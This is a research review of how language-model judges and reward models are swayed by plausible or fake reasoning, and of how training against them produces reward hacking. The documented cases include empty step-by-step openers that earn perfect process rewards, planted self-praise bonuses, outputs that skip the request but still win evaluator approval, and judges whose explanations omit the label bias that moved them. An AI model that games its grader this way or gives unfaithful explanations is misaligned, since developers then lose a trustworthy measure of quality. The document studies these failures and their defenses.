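Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, surrounded real answers with text that imitates reasoning. In their benchmark, THEATER, a judge chooses between two options. Some tests put a short cue between the options: "wait wait", "Let me think", or a phrase announcing second thoughts. Others add a passage after both options that supports the wrong one through a brief assertion that most experts agree, a longer step-by-step argument, or a pretended change of mind. They tested 17 models on four sets of human preferences and four sets of factual multiple-choice questions.

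The short cues lowered accuracy by 10–15% on the most vulnerable preference sets and typically by 2–9% on the factual ones. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1 on preferences fell from 0.79 to 0.65. Among the added passages, the brief assertion lowered accuracy the most. Models trained to reason before answering changed their choice after a short cue more often than standard models did, but they resisted the fake arguments better on factual questions. Warning the models about surface cues or telling them to reflect again raised accuracy on facts by up to 10%. These prompts had little effect on preferences, and reflection sometimes made the reasoning models 8% less accurate.

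These results are weaker evidence about fake *reasoning* than the benchmark's name suggests. In the tests with short cues, the wrong option always came second, directly after the cue. "Let me think" may favour whatever follows it, and would then have raised accuracy if the right option had been there. The longer passages aren't part of either candidate, so a judge could treat them as a hint from whoever wrote the question. That would explain why a bare appeal to experts, which looks least like reasoning, had the largest effect. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.7, where repeated runs can differ, so some choices would have changed without any cue.

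Answer length may sway judges less than it used to. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, including models from April 2026, and found almost no general preference for longer answers (a bias below 0.011 under a single grading rubric). But Subramanian found that GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11.3 percentage points of accuracy on pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate. Both findings can be right, since a judge may have no general preference for length and still mistake elaboration for correctness when it can't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

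### Reasoning that supports a wrong answer

The reasoning a judge sees usually supports the answer that comes with it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges grade the same answers with and without the reasoning text that had produced them, and gave the judges no reference answer. In one test, Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions of the kind people type into a search engine and got 23.2% right.

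A Qwen3-8B judge accepted 57.8% of answers when it saw only the answers, and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from about 50% to about 86%. In one example of misleading reasoning, the model answering the question was asked who the girl is in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". It placed the song on the wrong album, then built a consistent story around a woman who had nothing to do with the video.

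On grade-school arithmetic, the same leniency looked like an improvement. About 94% of the answers were correct, and the judge's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the reasoning, because it then accepted 99% of all answers. A judge that accepts every answer will score well on any test made up mostly of correct ones.

Tu and colleagues also tested which features of the text influenced the judges. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The answers stayed the same, but GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%. About 45% of the answers in this test were correct, so with the statements added, DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected nearly all the correct ones. Putting the same statements at the end lowered acceptance less for most judges, including GPT-4o.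 False statements usually lowered acceptance slightly more than true ones.

### A looser standard or poorer discrimination?

A judge may accept more wrong answers because it has become worse at telling right from wrong or because it has become more lenient with everything. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that can separate the two. It tested 14 multimodal judges, which take in images as well as text. Each judge saw a picture (a chart, a medical scan or an ordinary image), a question about it and a proposed answer, with no reference answer. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The researchers changed only the explanation next to the answer.

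On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers given without an explanation, 29.7% of those given with a plain justification, and 28.6% of those given with the model's chain of thought. Explanations written with 41 different persuasion techniques were no more persuasive than plain ones, as the judges still rejected 29.9% of the wrong answers. But the judges also rejected fewer right answers when they came with a plain justification (12.6%) than when they came without one (23.3%).

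Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as noticing a faint tone, turns those two rejection rates into separate measures. Let *W* be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and *R* the share of right answers that it rejects. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*)

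*c* = ½ [*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)]

Discrimination, *d*′, is zero if the judge rejects right and wrong answers equally often, and grows as the gap between the two rates widens. The criterion, *c*, falls as the judge becomes more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Calculated from the average rates, *d*′ was only slightly higher with plain justifications than without explanations (0.61 versus 0.54), but *c* was much lower (−0.84 versus −0.46).

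Cai and colleagues did the calculation separately for each judge and found the same pattern. The criterion fell by 0.39 with plain justifications and by 0.45 with chains of thought, both clearly different from zero. The average change in *d*′ was between +0.04 and +0.09, which could be due to chance. About half the judges discriminated slightly better and the rest slightly worse, so the average does not show that discrimination held steady for every judge.

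A developer can partly correct for a judge's leniency by requiring a higher score before accepting an answer, but changing the threshold can't restore a lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The correction fails when only some answers come with explanations, because the judge is then more lenient toward the systems that explain their answers. Leniency is also hard to detect from overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points here because the judges accepted nearly as many extra right answers as extra wrong ones.

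The control conditions show that an explanation had to support the particular answer to make the judges more lenient. Generic text that resembled an explanation but said nothing about the question made them very slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made all 14 much stricter. Zhao and colleagues found, by contrast, that an empty opener can pass, but in their test the opener replaced the answer, and the judge had a reference that it may have relied on instead.

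Explanations specific to an answer could overturn even confident verdicts. Judges accepted answers they had rated "definitely incorrect" 36–39% of the time when given a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when given the generic text. Being able to answer a question correctly gave only partial protection. On 70 easy questions, judges answered correctly 93% of the time, but persuasive explanations lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

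By contrast, two of the newest judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers on the main set when they saw explanations, although Luna became more lenient on a second set of images. Telling judges to be conservative raised rejection of wrong answers by a quarter on average, and having them answer the question first raised it by 13%. The effects varied by model, and the conservative instruction made one judge slightly worse.

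### Claims about what an agent did

Judges also grade the work of agents. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) used records of 800 attempts at web tasks, each with the agent's screenshots, actions and reasoning text. The researchers rewrote only the reasoning, so the agent's actions were the same in both versions, and asked nine models whether the agent had succeeded.

Reasoning that claimed progress the agent had not made swayed the judges more than reasoning that merely sounded careful. The judges could have caught the false claims by looking at the screenshots, and those with stronger visual reasoning did so more often. Warning the judges not to trust the agent's account helped only partly. For GPT-4o, it cut the rise in false positives from 27 percentage points to 18. Some safeguards also made judges miss more real successes.

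As in the controls in Cai and colleagues' study, what the text asserted mattered more than its tone. A style filter would therefore miss the worst cases, so the judge has to compare the claims with the record.

### When seeing the reasoning helps

Strong judges are sometimes more accurate when they can see the reasoning. On the factual questions in Tu and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgments were correct 75.8% of the time when it saw only the answers and 84.0% when it also saw the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy rose from 63.4% to 76.2%.

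In one of their examples, Qwen3-8B answered that Toyota came to the United States in 1958, but the reference answer was 1957. Its reasoning wavered between dates and mentioned that some sources might give 1957 for the first import. A judge that reads the reasoning can take this doubt into account, while a judge that sees only the answer cannot.

Part of the gain, however, comes from the mix of answers. On these questions the reasoning mostly made strong judges stricter. Because about 77% of the answers were wrong, a stricter judge would score better even if it were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Claude's false positive rate fell from about 29% to 8%, but the share of *right* answers that it rejected rose from 9% to 44%. By the formulas above, its *d*′ fell from about 1.9 to 1.6, a drop small enough to be chance with 500 questions. If half the answers had been right and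 Claude had made errors at the same rates, its accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74%. DeepSeek-V3.1 would still have gained, but only from 73% to 76%.

The advantage also depends on which model wrote the reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied both the answers and the reasoning, every judge, including the strong ones, became more likely to accept the answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for a judge working without references, which correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. Errors are harder to find in well-written text, and expressions of doubt may be too. A model trained to win the judge's approval might stop expressing doubt.

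There is more promising evidence for judges that do some of the work themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined judges' verdicts on ARC puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. When strong judges were right, they had nearly always derived or tested the answer independently. When judges accepted a wrong solution, 89–100% of the time they did so because they adopted the proposed rule and reran the proposer's own examples, without trying the rule on the grid that mattered. This would have looked as diligent in the judge's text as an independent check.

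Reasoning before the verdict can make judges more accurate. In Subramanian's tests, it raised GPT-5.6's accuracy on JudgeBench from 84.4% to 93.1% and Qwen3.5-4B's from 65.6% to 84.0%. Tu and colleagues did not let their judges reason first, so their results may understate what current judges can do. But Zhao and colleagues found that reasoning could also make a judge worse. When they asked Qwen2.5-7B to think step by step and took the majority of five verdicts, its false positive rate on empty openers rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Qwen2.5-7B is a much older model, and it was given a reference answer. The two findings could both hold if reasoning helps a judge that uses it to test the response, but hurts one that uses it to solve the problem and then doesn't check what the response contained.

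### Reasons that leave out what moved the verdict

Developers often ask judges to explain their verdicts, partly so that people can spot bias. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether the explanations reveal such bias. They gave two judges 100 pairs of answers to general-knowledge questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and attached a made-up label to each text, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. Then they swapped the labels and asked the judges again.

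GPT-4o picked the first answer in 72% of pairs when it was labeled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, and in 42% when the dates were swapped. The texts were the same in both conditions, so the labels account for the 30-point difference. None of the judge's explanations mentioned the labels; they cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

A judge might reasonably prefer the newer answer because an explanation of science from 1950 may be out of date, but it could have stated that reason. The reason is also less convincing for short stories, where GPT-4o's judgments still shifted by 16 points.

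A larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), used six judges and more kinds of label. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories swung by 71 points depending on the date label, which its explanations never mentioned. Two judges mentioned the dates more often, but mainly when judging factual answers. Gemma 3 27B did so in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57%, though their verdicts still swung by 37 and 32 points. On the stories, their verdicts swung nearly as much but the mentions fell to 0% and 5%, so a judge's explanations may reveal a bias on one task and omit it on another.

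The explanations were short and the judges in both studies are now old, so explanations from current models may reveal more. Still, like the policy reasons given by the refund model that approves every premium member, these explanations can be valid without being faithful. Swapping the labels exposed a bias that reading the explanations would not have revealed.

Repeating the judgment would not have exposed it either. Norman and colleagues found two judges in commercial use that gave the same verdict on more than 95% of repeat runs but were strongly influenced by the order in which the responses appeared.

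### Fixing the evidence before choosing

If a judge forms a preference and then looks for reasons, one remedy is to make it collect the evidence first. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call their version Proof-Before-Preference. The judge compares two summaries of a document in three stages:

1. It writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the passages that support each note. It may not give a verdict yet.
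2. The software locks the notes, and the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only what is in them.
3. It adds up the scores, ranks the summaries and justifies the ranking from the locked notes.

Tapwal and colleagues compared this with asking for a verdict directly and with telling the judge to consider the same four criteria before deciding. Most of their tests used two paraphrases of the same summary, so the correct verdict was a tie. They attached false labels to the summaries, asked for a verdict, then revealed the true labels and asked again. Judges using either of the simpler methods changed their verdict 75–85% of the time, compared with 5–22% for judges with locked evidence.

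When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text or gave it a more confident tone, judges given only the list of criteria shifted towards it more than judges given no criteria. Locking the evidence nearly removed this shift. Headings such as "completeness" may give a judge a way to justify a preference for length.

The test favored the method in two ways. A judge that can't edit its notes can't easily change its verdict when the labels change, so some of the stability comes from the lock and not from better judgment. And because most pairs were equal in content, a judge that called every pair a tie would have scored very well. The locked-evidence judges did call more ties, so the method would also need to be tested on whether they still choose the better summary when there is one. The test covered only summarization and five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and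 the results have no confidence intervals.

Locking also can't control which evidence the judge selects. A judge that sees the labels before taking notes can quote the strengths of one summary and the flaws of the other, and every later step will follow correctly from biased notes. Hiding labels and authors' names until the notes are complete would prevent this if the developer knows which cues to hide. Persuasive reasoning is harder to hide because it is often what the judge has to grade. A simple program can check that the quoted words appear in the document, but they may still be irrelevant, as with Barali and Paudel's padded lists.

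## What happens when a model is trained to win a grader's approval?

Most of the error rates so far come from text that no model had been trained to write for the grader being tested. Reinforcement learning can turn a mistake that a grader makes on one answer in a thousand into one it makes on nearly all of them. This happened when Zhao and colleagues' model stopped answering questions and wrote only "Thought process:".

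### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A school that wants better exam results, for example, can drill its pupils in exam technique. To apply the law to an LLM judge, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the judge's score into three parts:

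score = quality + bias + noise

Quality is what the developers want. Bias is whatever else the judge systematically rewards, such as length or self-praise, and noise is random error.

Suppose there is no noise, and quality and bias are independent and normally distributed (each follows a bell curve) with an average of 0. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 and bias has a standard deviation of σ. A developer samples *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let *e*(*n*) be the expected maximum of *n* draws from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The winner's expected score is *e*(*n*) × √(1 + σ²). Quality makes up 1/(1 + σ²) of that, which is its share of the variance, so

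expected quality of the winner = *e*(*n*) / √(1 + σ²)

With 100 answers, *e*(*n*) is about 2.5. The rounded results are:

| Standard deviation of the bias | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

The most biased grader gives its winning answer the highest score, but that answer is worse than the ones other graders pick. Selecting by score still improves quality, and choosing from more answers improves it further. With a bias of 2, choosing from 10,000 answers instead of 100 raises the expected quality from 1.1 to 1.7. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed, because the correlation between measure and goal falls towards zero very slowly.

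Quality can fall if extreme biases are more common than in a bell curve. The highest scores then come almost entirely from bias, and the winner's expected quality drops towards the average. For it to drop below the average, high bias has to go together with low quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs such a case, where the goal is lowest when the measure is highest.

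A small change to the example has the same effect. Suppose the bias again has a standard deviation of 1, but one answer in a thousand contains a trick that gives it a quality of −3 and a bias of 10. Its score of 7 is higher than the score of almost any honest answer. The highest-scoring of 100 answers still gains about 1.3 units of quality on average, because 90% of samples that size contain no trick. The highest-scoring of 1,000 loses about 1.1 on average, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 almost certainly contains the trick. A developer who tested the grader on 100 answers would probably have seen nothing wrong.

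Reinforcement learning goes further than selection because it changes the model so that the trick is no longer rare. Wang, Hao and colleagues define reward hacking as training in which average bias rises while average quality stays level or falls. Picking the best of 100 in the first example would not count as reward hacking, because quality improves.

### Which tricks a model finds first

Researchers usually can't observe quality directly or tell a judge's many biases apart, so Wang, Hao and colleagues added a known bias. An ordinary LLM judge graded each answer, and the training score included a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a certain format. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each bonus on instruction-following tasks and health questions.

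In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell. The self-praise bonus did the most damage on health questions. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

The model began exploiting a feature sooner when that feature was already more common in good answers. Early in training on health questions, blessings were about as common in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the model began exploiting them at around step 68. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and the model began exploiting it at around step 460. The order was similar on the instruction tasks. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, the features that graders of reasoning text would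 most naturally look for are also the ones a model would exploit soonest, because they accompany good work.

The hacking was often hard to detect from a single output. Two monitors that examined outputs one step at a time missed it in three of the six runs. An agent instead compared outputs from early and late in training, guessed what trick the model was using, and counted how often that trick appeared. This agent found the hacking in all six runs and dated its start to within 20 steps on average. All six runs contained hacking, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

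### Rewarding each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, so a high score should be harder to get from it than from a judge that gives one overall grade. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two open process reward models for mathematics. The Skywork model estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the last estimate is the score for the whole solution. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, and the lowest step score is the score for the whole solution.

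The researchers altered solutions or questions and recorded the average change in the score, which runs from 0 to 1. A good grader should ignore changes in style and react strongly to errors.

| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Numbers in the question changed, so that the solution no longer fits | −0.85 | −0.45 |
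| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models passed the tests of style. On logic, Qwen's score changed sharply in response to altered numbers and many of the unfounded assumptions, though other assumptions barely affected it. Skywork's score changed much less. Tiwari and colleagues also paired solutions with unrelated questions, but their text and summary table give conflicting results on which model detected the mismatch more often.

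They conclude that such models detect fluency and do not verify reasoning. That conclusion seems too strong for Qwen, whose score fell by 0.85 when the numbers no longer matched. Its insensitivity to a missing question suggests a narrower weakness. A grader can check each step for errors without checking whether the steps make progress toward an answer.

Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, with the process reward model's score as the only reward. With the Qwen grader, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no wrong step because it makes no mathematical claim. It is nearly the same as one of the openers that fooled the judges in Zhao and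 colleagues' tests.

Against a smaller version of the Skywork grader, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one problem in thirty. (The abstract sums up the two runs as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.) Here the model wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of the gain came from wording, the researchers rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it, but only 0.472 once the solutions were in different words. Wording therefore accounts for

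(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

of the gain. The remaining 57% survived the rephrasing, but it can't have come from many correct solutions, given the accuracy in training. Perhaps the model had learned to include the kinds of step that usually lead to an answer.

The experiment was a hard test for the graders in one respect, because the trained model had only 1.5 billion parameters and could solve almost none of the problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. A more capable model might have improved for a while before it began to exploit the score. Still, the two runs show that a model can get a near-perfect score for reasoning without any correct reasoning.

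The rule for combining step scores affects which imitations score well. Suppose three sound steps score 0.9 each and a wrong one scores 0.1. The average is 0.7, but adding four harmless steps that score 0.9 raises it to 0.8. The minimum stays at 0.1 however much padding the model adds. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) found that padding a wrong solution often raised the Qwen model's average but rarely its minimum. Yet Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum with that same model, and that rule made an empty sentence unbeatable. When Shihab and Afrin retrained the grader on the padded solutions, fewer attacks worked, but the strongest of those that still did had up to about two-thirds of the original effect.

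Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining step scores with a check of the final answer. This would reject both the empty sentence and the elaborate wrong solutions, but only for questions whose answers a program can check. A reward for correct answers alone also requires checkable answers, and it does not directly reward or penalize the steps.

### Judges that reason before they grade

A program can't check essays or advice against a correct answer, so developers often use an LLM judge to supply the reward. Judges are usually more accurate when they reason before judging. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) tested whether reasoning also makes them harder to exploit.

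The researchers used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as their standard of quality. It graded about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges to reproduce its grades. Some of these judges gave a grade straight away, while others first wrote out their reasoning, a step they had learned by imitating the large judge's reasoning. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training other language models, and the large judge graded the results from time to time.

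The judges that gave a number straight away failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most models trained against them eventually got close to the top score from their own judge, but their grades from the large judge rose for a while and then fell. When the judge used in training was larger, these grades peaked higher and fell later. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model did not prevent the fall, and neither did giving the small judge a rubric that the large judge had written for each request.

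With the reasoning judges, the large judge's grades kept rising, steeply so from around step 700 to 1,000. But a model trained from Llama-3.1-8B had learned to leave the user's request unfulfilled and add text that led evaluators to approve of the response anyway. It used this same formula in all 100 outputs that the researchers inspected.

GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, also favored the same outputs. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with another model's, the Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of the far more capable Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and models trained from two other starting points scored lower overall. Liu and colleagues rewrote the large judge's instructions several times to warn it about the pattern, but this did not work.

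The judges' agreement with the large judge on ordinary answers did not predict how it would grade the models trained against them. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the reasoning judge used to train the Llama model scored 85.9. The largest judge without reasoning scored 87.8, or 89.7 with a rubric, so a developer choosing by agreement would have preferred the judges whose models the large judge later graded low. Another reasoning judge, which was not given the large judge's reasoning, scored 85.1, and the models trained against it also received low grades from the large judge.

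The small judges may have learned the large judge's blind spots by imitating its reasoning, which would explain why the same text fooled both. It would not explain GPT-4.1's verdicts unless models from different companies share some of these blind spots. A second judge is a poor safeguard if it has the same weakness as the first, and in this study only human readers noticed the problem.

Neither of the deceived judges is among the best today. In Subramanian's tests, notes addressed to the evaluator almost never changed Claude Opus 5.5's verdict. But those notes were fixed in advance, while a model in training keeps trying different outputs until it finds something that works.

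### Two ways to exploit a rubric

A rubric leaves a judge less discretion. It lists criteria for a particular request, and a language model, called the verifier, decides whether the answer meets each one. If criterion *k* has weight *w*ₖ, and *s*ₖ is 1 when the verifier credits it and 0 otherwise, the usual reward is

reward = Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

The shop's rubric for refund decisions might require the text to compare the two dates with the 30-day limit and to describe the item's condition. A verifier that credits "Item condition reviewed" as a description has applied the rubric wrongly. If the model instead invents a scratch on the item, it has described a condition, and a verifier could correctly give it credit. In that case the rubric is at fault because it doesn't require the description to be true.

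Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three frontier models on a reference panel rejected.

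| Verifier | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Most of the new rewards the model was getting from the weak verifier by the end were therefore undeserved. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on medical questions. The verifier made three kinds of error about equally often: it accepted part of a requirement as the whole, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted text on the right topic that did not make the required point. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many errors, but in nearly the same proportions.

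The rubrics remained flawed even with the strong verifier. The panel compared the original model's answers to medical questions with those of the model trained using that verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

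The rubrics are a likely reason. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9% went to criteria that prohibited something or tested whether a claim was true. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. As training went on, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational and that they ran each training set-up only once.

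The judges without a rubric are not a neutral standard either, since some patients or doctors might accept a longer answer for completeness. The rise in false claims is harder to excuse than the added length. The model trained with the strong verifier scored steadily higher on HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote. But about three-quarters of the weight in those rubrics also rewards answers for including particular content, so HealthBench may have the same gap.

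### What stronger verifiers can fix

Replacing a weak verifier with a stronger one is the most direct remedy for errors in applying a rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs, it also cut the loss of overall quality, as rated without the rubric, by more than half on medical questions and by about four-fifths on scientific ones. The main obstacle is cost, because the verifier has to grade every answer the model produces in training.

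A developer who can't afford a strong verifier can try to stop training before performance declines. With the weak verifier, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. The training reward kept climbing, so it couldn't be used to detect the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require an outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and a program then calculates how probable those answers are under the same model without the rubric. As the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it, the answers' probabilities with and without the rubric move closer together.

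This signal followed the panel's rubric scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of them in every run. It should show when a model has stopped learning what the rubric rewards, but probably not whether the rubric rewards the wrong things, since a model that has fully learned a bad rubric would look like a success.

### Dropping criteria at random

Another approach keeps the weak verifier but makes its mistakes harder for the model to rely on. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random share of the rubric's criteria at each training step. The training method samples 16 answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The verifier grades all 16 with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

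Dropping criteria at random does not change which answers score higher on average, but it makes the reward vary more for answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by six points on one criterion, while another leads by one point on each of six. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by three points on average, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first and only about 1.2 for the second. Training should therefore reinforce broad improvements more reliably than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, and their experiments don't establish that it is why the method works.

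They trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the results on separate benchmarks. Claude gave the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, these scores:

| Criteria dropped | Medical, best score | Medical, average late in training | Science, best score | Science, average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
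| About half | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The best scores with and without dropout are nearly the same on medical questions and only about two points apart on scientific ones. Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak, and much of the decline remains. On scientific questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 without it. A developer who could run regular checks with a strong judge might do about as well without dropout by stopping training at the peak. Dropout is more useful to someone who doesn't know when the peak has passed.

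Across the three model sizes, the late gains reached 3 points on medical questions and 7 on scientific ones, though the smallest model gained nothing on medical questions with half the criteria dropped. Dropping 60% made the largest model slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered the task. Nearly all these results come from single training runs, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

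The method works less well when criteria repeat. One medical rubric had several criteria for the age at which children typically suffer a particular elbow injury, so if one was dropped, an answer could still earn the reward from the others. If three criteria are equivalent and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group together. This raised Claude's late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across both subjects and all three sizes.

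They also tried the opposite approach, an existing method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers. Late in training, the model scored 27.0 on medical questions, lower than with no intervention. Those criteria may be the ones the model is starting to exploit, in which case giving them more weight would speed up the exploitation.

Dropout can only select from the criteria a rubric already has, so if the shop's full rubric doesn't penalize an invented scratch, a random half of it won't either.

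### Attacking the rubric before training

Gaps call for a better rubric, and one way to find them is to look for bad answers that get full marks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate this search before training begins. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written by a language model and repeats a cycle:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but contains a serious defect.
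2. The verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails a criterion and a reviewer model finds that the valid criteria are still intact.

The cycle runs at most seven times and ends early after three rounds without an accepted revision. In one of the paper's examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The answer passed because the original rubric covered only the name of the capital. The revised rubric catches the error. The same process could find the invented scratch if the judge could check it against the shop's record of the item.

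Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one go. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers, and some of the repairs may have penalized good answers for faults that nobody had confirmed. The rubrics improved without growing much longer, from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one set of tests.

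The rubrics also worked well as training rewards. Models trained with them came first in 13 of 15 comparisons across three starting models and several benchmarks. They led every comparison that corrected for length or style, which suggests they weren't winning through padding.

This is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The study reports final scores and does not track how the reward diverged from an independent measure of quality during training. GPT-4.1 also assigned those final scores, partly on Arena-Hard, and Liu and colleagues' model had used its formula to score well with that same judge and benchmark. A model could in principle learn something that raises both its rubric and benchmark scores without improving its answers. A stronger test would be to train models with the original and the repaired rubrics for equally long and have people, or judges with different weaknesses,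 grade the outputs during training.

The attacks can also miss tricks that appear only after hundreds of training steps. *MetaRubric* (2026) addresses this by revising the criteria during training, in response to errors in the trained model's answers. Both approaches still need a way to recognize bad answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric, and an answer that fools the judge never leads to a repair.

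## Do human readers judge reasoning better?

People would reject some of the texts that fool LLM judges, since nobody would accept "Thought process:" as the answer to a maths problem. They can also use their knowledge of the subject and look things up. But like LLM judges, they see only the text, and they take shortcuts of their own.

### Signs of effort

One shortcut is to judge work by how much effort seems to have gone into it. In *The Effort Heuristic* (2004), Justin Kruger, Derrick Wirtz and colleagues showed people a poem and told some that it took 4 hours to write and others that it took 18. The second group rated it more highly. In a similar experiment with paintings, the stated effort swayed self-described art experts as well as novices. In a third, with medieval armour, the stated effort mattered more when the picture was blurry.

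These experiments tested how people judge art and craft, not reasoning. A long chain of thought may give readers a similar cue, and some chatbots also display how long they spent "thinking". *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed responses that were assertive, flattering or long.

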